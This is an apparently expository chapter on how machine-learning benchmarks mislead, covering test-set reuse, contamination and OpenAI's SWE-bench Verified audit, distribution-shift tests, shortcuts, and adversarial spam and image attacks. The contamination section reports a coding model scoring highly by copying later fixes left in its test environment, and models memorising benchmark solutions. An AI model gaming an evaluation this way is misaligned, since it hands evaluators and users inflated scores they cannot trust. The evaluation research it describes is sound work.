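Competitions on the website Kaggle offer evidence of how much harm test-set reuse does in practice. The organisers divide the hidden test data into a public part, on which participants see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which is used only once, for the final ranking. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public part. This is good evidence that ordinary reuse does less harm than the worst-case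 theory allows. But Kaggle limits how many entries a team may submit each day, and most competitions last only months.

Developers may be unintentionally following something like the Ladder, since they usually build on a method only when it clearly beats the previous best. Recht and colleagues also suggest that most classifiers are too similar for tuning to do much harm. They found little evidence to decide between these explanations.

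### When the answers are in the training data

When a test set is reused, information about it reaches a system only through the system's scores. Contamination is more direct, because the test cases or their answers are in the material the system trained on. Contamination violates the condition that the test data are independent of the system.

For most of ImageNet's history, developers could meet this condition by keeping the training and test images apart. This is harder with language models and image–text models because their training data come from the web, which also contains benchmarks, copies of their questions and discussions of them. Developers may therefore include this material in the training data without noticing.

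A little contamination can change a ranking. If a model solves a share $c$ of unfamiliar tasks and has memorised the answers to a share $e$ of the test, its score is $c + e(1-c)$. A model that solves 70% of unfamiliar tasks and has memorised a fifth of the answers scores 76%, ahead of a model that solves 75% and has memorised none.

Outsiders can look for signs that a model has already seen the test questions. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could supply it. A model can work out a right answer by reasoning, but it is hard to see how it could guess the exact wording of a wrong one without having seen the question. But Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable, so finding no signs of exposure is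 weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that contamination and faulty scoring can occur together. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before programmers fixed it. The model changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released this set in 2024 after experts screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

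In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. That six-point rise is not much larger than the five-point margin of error for comparing two scores on 500 tasks.

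OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
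- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model tended to fail them. Tasks with unfair tests are likely to be overrepresented in such a sample, just as mislabeled images are among ImageNet's hard cases. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not examine the 362 tasks outside the sample in this audit. Even so, 16.4% is higher than the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated the year before. They had manually checked 40 tasks that five leading systems all failed and judged 14 invalid. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best systems had little room left for legitimate improvement.

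OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. It could have learned this from the release notes, as a human programmer might, so the example shows knowledge of the project but not necessarily of the benchmark.

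The company then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 rounds, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 had been given the solution, so another model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. All three models had memorized details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, reproduced the description and the repair, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair from a short hint.

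This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the solutions in training. It doesn't show how many points that exposure added to their scores, because OpenAI published selected examples and no estimate of what the models would have scored without it. The company's statement that improvements now "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible but goes beyond the published evidence.

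An agent can also find answers during the test. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its developers had left each project's full history in the test environment, and the model copied the later repairs from it. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes the history after the date of each problem and cuts off internet access, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which is now labelled "Flawed".

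### Private, dated and rebuilt tests

The most direct remedy is to keep the test private. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write for an evaluation and never publish. But outsiders then can't check the answer key, and the SWE-bench audit shows how much an answer key needs checking. They also have to trust the test's owner, who may have an interest in the result. Even a private test can be exposed, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to that developer.

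When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose makers use some private company code to limit contamination. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models solved only about 23% of its tasks at its release, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They concede that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so the gap does not isolate the effect of contamination. OpenAI found a few cases of exposure in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, though no model could reproduce a complete repair. The software company Faros AI reports in *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* that OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

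Evaluators can instead use questions that people wrote after a model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, adds new ones over time for this reason. By contrast, half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are from 2020 or earlier. Dated questions stay public, so anyone can check them, but the evaluator must know when each model's training data ended and find newer questions for every new model. Newer questions may also be easier or harder than older ones. Brand and Denain mention a related benchmark on which a model did better on problems from after its training data ended. Contamination would produce the reverse, and they suggest that the newer problems may have been easier.

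Rebuilding a test, as Recht and colleagues did, lets evaluators directly compare results on old and new cases of supposedly the same kind. It takes a lot of work, and their results show that a lower score on the new test doesn't prove contamination. Evaluators can learn more by also testing older models whose training ended before the original test appeared. If these models' scores drop as much as those of newer models, the new cases are probably harder. If only the newer models' scores drop, prior exposure is the more likely cause. This comparison works only if the older models can do a reasonable share of the tasks. Once the rebuilt test is on the web, it too can end up in training data.

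## Testing on other kinds of images

Classifiers lost 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, even though its photographs came from the same website as ImageNet's and showed the same classes. Images in practical use can differ far more, such as blurred photographs, hand drawings or scans from another hospital's scanner. A distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of cases in the test set and those found elsewhere, and researchers have built test sets to introduce particular shifts.

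### How the main tests work

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation photographs after a computer has damaged them. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), used 15 kinds of damage, including blur, random noise, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Some kinds make a picture much harder to recognise than others, so they compare a classifier's errors with AlexNet's. If $E_{c,s}(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on damage of kind $c$ at strength $s$, its score for that kind is

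$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}(\text{AlexNet})},$$

and its overall score is the average over the 15 kinds. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On undamaged photographs it makes only about 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost much of its lead when the pictures got worse.

Each damaged picture has an undamaged original, so if a classifier's answer changes, the damage must be the cause. But the damage is less realistic than the photographs. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while ImageNet-C's fog is a pattern laid over the whole picture. Volkov and colleagues point out that the test also keeps ImageNet's wrong labels.

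ObjectNet varies the angle and setting of its photographs. Most pictures of a chair on the web show it upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They collected 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) report in *ImageNot* that standard ImageNet classifiers lose 40–45 points on ObjectNet. Ali Borji (2021) found that cropping the photographs to the object recovered 10 to 15 points, so some of the errors came from other things in the picture, not from the odd angles and rooms.

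ImageNet-R replaces photographs with 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so a ResNet-50 scores close to zero on it by design, and only the scores of other classifiers are informative.

WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects shifts that arise in practice. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe three of its image collections:

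- In Camelyon17, a classifier looks for tumours in small pieces of tissue. The test pieces come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set and that stains and scans its slides differently.
- In iWildCam, it names the animal in a picture from an automatic wildlife camera. The test cameras are in new places, with other angles, lighting and backgrounds.
- In FMoW, it says what a satellite image shows. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst.

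In the WILDS experiments, the standard network correctly classified about 93% of new tissue images from the hospitals it was trained on, but only about 70% of images from a hospital it wasn't trained on.

### From the first scores to recent ones

These drops are large, but most of the results date from 2019 to 2021. For DINOv3, published in 2025, Meta first trained a model on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images, then trained a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels. The table compares the published results for the largest version of DINOv3 with those of a standard ResNet-50.

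| Test | ResNet-50 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 36.1% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-C, errors relative to AlexNet's (lower is better) | 76.7% | 19.6% |

On ObjectNet, DINOv3 reaches 79.0%. Perception Encoder, an image–text model that Meta also released in 2025, reaches 88.2% on ObjectNet and 85.4% on ImageNet. The ObjectNet test has 113 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so the higher score doesn't show that the odd photographs have become easier than the normal ones. ImageNet-R also has fewer classes, with 200. ResNet-50 scored about 92% on ordinary photographs of those classes and 56 points lower on the renditions.

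The newer models are better at recognising sketches and cluttered kitchens. But their web-scale training data contains plenty of both, so the tests no longer show how these models perform on kinds of pictures they haven't seen. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) cites a study by Fang and colleagues of why image–text models remain so accurate across different kinds of images. The study found that the most likely cause was the greater variety of the training images, rather than the size of the training set or the use of captions. A high score on ImageNet-R is therefore weak evidence that a model will work for a hospital whose scans look like nothing on the web.

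### Shortcuts: texture and hospital marks

One reason scores fall is that a classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the reference label in the benchmark but isn't what the task is about. If cows in the training pictures nearly always stand on grass, grass is a useful clue that a picture shows a cow, both in training and on test pictures from the same source. Researchers therefore can't detect the shortcut from an ordinary test score, and have to use pictures that show cows without grass or grass without cows.

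In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. In a normal photograph, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the classifier used. The researchers made 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. They then showed the images to people and to neural networks. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

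A picture of a cat with elephant skin has no correct answer, so this result shows a preference rather than a mistake. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. The original network had relied on texture because texture worked on its training set.

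John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on X-rays from both hospitals and from a third, Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH ones did, so a network could do well by identifying where an X-ray came from.

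The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. This is one minus the area used for the spam filters, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new X-rays from the two training hospitals, the network scored 0.931. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital would have given 0.861. At Indiana, where knowing the hospital didn't help, the network's score fell to 0.815.

Patients and diagnoses also differ between hospitals, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the network used the shortcut. To check, the researchers first trained a network to identify the hospital. It was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays, so the X-rays did contain clues to where they were taken. The researchers then selected X-rays so that the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals were either equal or ten times apart. With the tenfold difference, the network did better on X-rays from those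 hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. With equal rates, it did about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals.

Maps of the image areas that influenced the network highlighted, among other things, the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. These tokens look different at each hospital. The researchers did not erase the tokens and repeat the test, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from them. Scanners and image processing also leave traces in the images.

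Shortcuts in medicine can include doctors' rules of thumb as well as marks on an image. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists these rules alongside textures, backgrounds and rare words in text. It also warns that models can use gender or race as shortcuts, which leads to repeated errors on minority groups even when average accuracy is high.

### Putting objects on the wrong background

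Kai Xiao and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted each one onto two other backgrounds, one from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a random class. The cutting and pasting might itself confuse a classifier, but it was done to both pictures, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the information in the background. Classifiers did worse with the random backgrounds. When the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, classifiers got up to 87.5% of the pictures wrong.

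That search gives every classifier a different test, so nobody can compare the results. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) looked for one pairing of objects and backgrounds that is hard for many classifiers. The experiment used eight kinds of object (cars, buses, dogs, trucks, cats, airplanes, horses and trains) and eight kinds of background, such as sky, sea and buildings. A pairing gives each kind of object its own kind of background, and there are 40,320 ways to do this.

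Li divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves with a similar range of accuracy. The first half classified pictures of objects pasted onto backgrounds in every combination, and Li picked the pairing of objects and backgrounds on which it did worst. Li then tested the second half on 1,600 photographs not used to choose that pairing, comparing its accuracy on the hard pairing with its accuracy on 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. To control for the effect of pasting, Li also pasted every object back onto its own background and excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800.

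For the 14 classifiers that remained, average accuracy fell from 50.3% on the random pairings to 43.7% on the hard pairing. The likely range for this 6.6-point drop is 4.2 to 8.8 points, and a further set of new photographs gave a drop of 7.1. On the photographs Li had used to choose the pairing, the drop was 7.4 points, but this was partly luck because Li had chosen the worst of 40,320 candidates. After allowing for that, Li could be confident only of a drop of at least 1.3 points, so the evidence rests on the new photographs.

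Two combinations account for 4.6 of the 6.6 points. Accuracy dropped by 23 points for airplanes in front of buildings and by 14 points for trucks on the sea. When Li removed these objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. Rarity doesn't explain both cases. In the collection that supplied the photographs, 2% of the pictures with a truck also show the sea, but 37% of those with an airplane also show a building.

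All the test pictures are composites, so it is unclear whether photographs of real trucks by the sea would cause the same errors. It is also unclear whether searching through every pairing was worthwhile, because the hardest of the 200 random pairings was almost as difficult as the hardest overall. It does seem clear that the accuracy of these classifiers depends on the background, and that the weaker ones depend on it more. The classifiers trained on more than the standard ImageNet set lost less accuracy, but there were only five of them.

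### When equal scores hide different systems

Suppose two classifiers both score 95%, but one recognises tumours by the shape of the cells and the other by the colour of the stain. Both fit the training data and the test set equally well. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The same training procedure and data can produce many equally accurate systems, and incidental details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which one the developer gets.

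The researchers trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random starting numbers. The 50 copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracies differed far more on some of the damaged images in ImageNet-C, such as the pixelated ones. The researchers found the same thing with networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Networks that were equally accurate on pictures from familiar cameras differed in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training set.

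The tissue images in WILDS give an extreme example. Miller and colleagues trained many networks and simpler classifiers on them. Among those with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. A wide range remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so it isn't all due to the random start. Adding altered copies of the training images narrowed the range considerably but didn't remove it.

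Some of this variation may come from the test set. Many tissue pieces come from the same slide and look alike, so they are no more independent than reading questions about the same passage. Miller and colleagues imitated this with the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and found that results on new images varied more when the test set was more repetitive. Even so, if three classifiers each score 95% on the old hospitals, a buyer can't use those scores to choose between them. Testing them on a few hundred labeled slides from the buyer's own hospital would help much more.

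### Why rankings often carry over

The tissue images are an exception. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models, including modern neural networks and much older methods, on pairs of old and new test sets. They found that accuracy on the two usually rises together in a very regular way. The table shows how closely the results follow a straight line, where 1 means that the score on the old images predicts the score on the new ones exactly.

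| Old images | New images | Fit to a line ($R^2$) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, FMoW | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

Longer training, more training data or different settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it. The lines are straight only after the researchers convert each accuracy to a different scale. The conversion, written $\Phi^{-1}$, gives the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve at which a percentage lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

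Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines can arise. Imagine each picture as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, with the two classes forming round clouds on opposite sides of the centre. The shift brings the clouds closer together by a factor $\alpha$, stretches each of them by a factor $\gamma$ and moves them in some random direction. A classifier that draws a flat boundary between the clouds, without knowing that direction, then has accuracies close to

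$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}).$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5% and one of 99% falls to 94.8%, so the better classifier stays ahead. The random movement hardly matters when there are many dimensions, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses. The error in the formula shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Real pictures don't form round clouds, so this illustrates how the classifiers' order can survive a shift but doesn't guarantee that it will.

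LAIONet and ImageNot, both of which Hardt helped build, test the same idea with pictures from other sources. For LAIONet, Shirali and Hardt searched 400 million captioned pictures from the web for ImageNet's classes. They selected pictures by caption alone, keeping a picture if its caption contained the name of a class and closely matched that class's definition. This left 822,000 pictures in 915 classes.

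ImageNet classifiers were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet's pictures than on ImageNet's. They lost another 5 to 10 points when Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it appears, partly because the classifiers did worse on the more common objects. LAIONet's pictures don't seem to be harder in general, since the accuracy of an image–text model that hadn't trained on ImageNet's labels differed by only two points between the two collections. That comparison may favour LAIONet, though, because part of the same model had helped select the captions.

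Shirali and Hardt trace the loss to how people chose the original pictures. Workers who see a photograph tend to accept it if it looks typical of its class, so ImageNet's pictures within a class resemble each other. A caption describes much less of the picture, so choosing by caption preserves more variety. LAIONet's pictures are significantly more varied in almost two thirds of the classes. The three versions of ImageNetV2 fit this explanation, since the versions whose pictures were selected by fewer workers are closer to LAIONet. The scores fell, but the rankings were stable, and Freiesleben and Zezulka count LAIONet among the evidence that ImageNet ranks classifiers reliably.

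ImageNot changes the classes as well. Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", and collected 1,000 web pictures for each by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. When researchers trained the main network designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs kept their ImageNet order. The comparison covered nine designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to networks of the 2020s. All nine had the same limited budget for adjusting their settings, so the researchers couldn't favour the ones they expected to win.

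The designs' accuracies range from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, which has messy labels. Each design improved on the earlier ones by about the same proportion on both datasets. This is strong evidence that researchers who chose designs by their ImageNet scores were not just fitting the peculiarities of ImageNet.

However, this is evidence about designs. A company that downloads a finished classifier to use on its own photographs doesn't retrain it from scratch, so any shortcuts the classifier learned remain. Nine designs spread over a decade are also easier to rank than the top five entries on a current leaderboard. Salaudeen and Hardt caution against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring how capable a model is.

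### Where the pattern breaks

Some shifts scatter the scores even without a shortcut. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ fell to 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the pictures do, with neighbouring pixels changing together. This agrees with their model, in which the scores can stop following a line if a shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. The relationship was also weak for the wildlife cameras, where $R^2$ was 0.54 for networks trained only on wildlife pictures. Networks that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line, with an $R^2$ of 0.88. Ranking the two kinds of network together is less reliable than ranking them separately.

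Salaudeen and Hardt cite work by Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained ImageNet networks on other image collections. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated strongly with accuracy on these collections, but on some of the smaller and older ones, the networks didn't rank in quite the same order.

The relation can even reverse, so that systems with better scores on the old images do worse on the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data and many features irrelevant to the task are together enough to cause this. A system can fit a wrong label only by using some irrelevant detail of the picture. Relying on such details does little harm while they stay the same but causes errors when they change, and a system that fits its training data more closely relies on more of them. The researchers prove the effect for simple linear classifiers.

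Two recent papers question the evidence for the pattern. If shortcuts are common, classifiers that exploit them should score higher on the old images and lower on the new ones, yet most published tests show both scores rising. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this is because the tests leave out the changes that would make shortcuts fail. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows can still score well on new photographs if the cows in them also stand on grass.

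The other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), searched widely used sets of shifted images for groups of pictures on which the relation is reversed. It found such groups in many of the sets, and some groups contained more than half of the pictures in their set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example in which some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, even though their average performance over all patients there still looked good.

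A search for pictures that reverse the models' ranking will probably find some in any large collection, so finding a group of them proves little. The result is more convincing because the pictures in a group have something recognisable in common and because, according to Li's summary, the reversal also appears in models left out of the search. The high correlations in Miller and colleagues' table remain correct as averages, but they don't guarantee that the classifier that is better overall is better for a particular kind of patient.

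Li's hard backgrounds, by contrast, didn't disrupt the ranking. On the new photographs, one classifier was reliably ahead of the other in 79 of 91 pairs, and none of these leads was clearly reversed on the hard pairing. ImageNet accuracy predicted results slightly better there than over all the backgrounds together. So a shortcut can lower every classifier's score by several points without changing their order. The order may change when some classifiers rely on the shortcut much more than others and the new pictures make it misleading.

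### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator should first list the conditions in which people will use the system. For a wildlife camera, these might include night, rain on the lens, a new forest, and animals that are rare in the training set. General tests such as ImageNet-C cover a few of these conditions, but a good score on artificial fog is only weak evidence of how the system will handle rain on a lens. The evaluator needs labeled pictures for the rest. If the camera will be used in a new forest, the evaluator must keep whole locations out of the training set, because pictures from the same location share a background.

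Some methods try to predict a classifier's accuracy on new pictures without labels, for example from how confident its answers are. They would save a lot of work, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when some groups of pictures contain a strong misleading clue, which is when an evaluator most needs a warning. The same kinds of method ranked classifiers fairly well on groups without such a clue.

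Results for each group should appear next to the average. A system that is right for 95% of 900 patients and 45% of another 100 has an average of 90%, which doesn't reveal the poor results in the smaller group. Researchers often study such failures with Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of the birds are on the background that matches their habitat, so a classifier could score 95% by looking only at the background, but it would get every seabird on land wrong. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gives 57.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

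Kumar also proposes a way to find the exceptional pictures when nobody has recorded each picture's group. After training, the network classifies every training picture twice, once as it is and once with a fixed small change. It usually gives the same answer both times for pictures that follow the general rule, such as seabirds on water. Its answer changes much more often for the exceptions, which it has had to memorise one by one. Giving these pictures more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst combination to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

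Each group needs enough pictures to give a reliable result. With 100 pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about eight points either way. The worst of 20 such groups will look bad partly by chance, so the evaluator should choose the groups before testing or check the worst one on new pictures.

If the evaluator suspects a particular shortcut, the most direct test is to remove the clue and leave everything else alone. The evaluator can cover the hospital's token, replace the background or repaint the texture. The edit needs its own control, as in Li's experiment, where pasting an object back onto its own background showed how much the pasting alone mattered. If covering the token lowers accuracy but covering an equally large empty corner doesn't, the system was probably using the token. Repeating the test on several training runs of the same system also helps because, with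 underspecification, one copy may use the clue and another may not.

Passing such a test shows only that the system doesn't depend on that one shortcut. ImageNet classifiers also used a watermark that is common in the pictures of one class, and few people would have thought to look for it. Removing a shortcut can also make a system worse at images that don't contain misleading clues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers took two models that answer questions about pictures, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and trained them further on images with misleading clues. The more kinds of misleading clue the training included, the better the models did on images with kinds they had not seen before, and the worse they did on images without any. Testing only on the misleading images would not have revealed this decline.

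## Testing against opponents who adapt

Spammers can find out which messages a filter lets through and send more of those, whereas fog or a new scanner changes pictures in the same way no matter which classifier will see them. A score on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how a system will do against opponents who adapt like this, because nobody chose the test cases to make that system fail.

### Average and worst case

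The expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, is an average over cases that come from some source regardless of the system. Now suppose an opponent can replace each case $x$ with any version from a set $A(x)$, for example every wording of an advertisement that still sells the product. The worst-case error counts a case as wrong if the system fails on any of these versions:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in A(X)} \ell(f(x'), Y)\right].$$

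Suppose a filter catches 99% of the spam in a test set that contains one version of each message. Each message could be worded in 1,000 ways, and the filter misses 1% of all these versions. If the misses are random, the chance that it catches all 1,000 versions of a message is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so a sender who can try every version gets practically every message through. With 100 attempts per message, about 63% of messages get through, and with ten attempts, about 10% do.

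Another filter with the same test score might instead miss every version of a fixed 1% of messages. Rewording would then not help the sender, and the filter's worst-case accuracy would still be 99%.

### Spam that changes because of the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The filter uses naive Bayes, a simple method in which each word in a message raises or lowers the log odds that the message is spam. The filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

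The sender can change a message $x$ into $x'$ at a cost $W(x,x')$, which might reflect the extra work or a less persuasive advertisement. Let $\text{LO}(x)$ be the message's log odds and $\text{gap}(x)$ the amount by which they exceed the threshold. The sender looks for the cheapest sufficient change:

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LO}(x) - \text{LO}(x') \ge \text{gap}(x).$$

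The sender makes the change only if it costs less than the sender gains from getting the message through.

The filter's developers then respond with a new filter. For each message that looks legitimate, it calculates which spam messages a sender could have disguised as that message, and raises its estimate of the probability that the message is spam accordingly.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 good messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A simulated sender could either add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms.

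| Filter and spam | Spam missed (of 481) | Good mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unchanged spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| New filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| New filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When the sender added words to the spam, the ordinary filter went from catching 80% of it to catching none. Its accuracy was still 83%, because most of the mail was legitimate. Changing the mail did far less damage when the sender did not adapt. Filters trained on this collection and tested on a different one did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection.

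The new filter's recovery is probably optimistic, because the filter was designed with knowledge of the sender's costs and options, and the sender knew the filter's. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. But they show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to evade them, so keeping a filter secret offers limited protection.

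The game also did not settle down when Dalvi and colleagues ran it for many rounds. The sender added innocent-looking words until the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam, then stopped using them. The filter then stopped associating those words with spam, and the sender used them again. In the setting where blocking good mail was penalized most heavily, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels.

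Collections of real spam also become outdated. *SpamDam* (2024) tested text-message spam filters on spam sent after their training data was collected. Filters trained on spam up to the end of 2012 or 2015 caught a significantly smaller share of the spam from 2018 onwards, and filters trained on more recent spam declined less. Filters can still score very well on old mail. *Classification of Spam Emails through Hierarchical Clustering and Supervised Learning* (2020) cites a filter with 99.89% accuracy on one popular collection and 98.76% on another, and points out that both consist of mail from the early 2000s and lack spammers' current tricks.

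Some of this ageing happens because the topics of spam change, even without any attempt at evasion. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how these topics come and go in waves. Words such as "Nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam until a particular scam became common. A filter's decline on later mail can therefore come from new products and new scams as well as from deliberate attempts to get past filters. The effect is the same for the owner of an old filter, but retraining on recent mail helps more with new topics than with senders who will react to the retrained filter.

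### Adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system fail. With images, the alteration is often too small for people to notice. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can calculate which way to shift each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely, shift all of them a little, and repeat.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2015 why such small shifts can matter so much. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a picture's $d$ colour values by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the total can move by

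$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. When all the weights are equally large, the attacker's change moves the total $\sqrt{d}$ times as far, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values. Neural networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows how a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail against an attacker.

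RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attacks that alter their input images. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The standard attack, AutoAttack, combines four methods. Classifiers with ordinary training usually score close to 0% on this test.

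Most of the ranked classifiers resist attacks because of adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. The table shows the highest robust accuracies. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The CIFAR figures are from RobustBench in April 2026, and the ImageNet figures and the last column are from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*.

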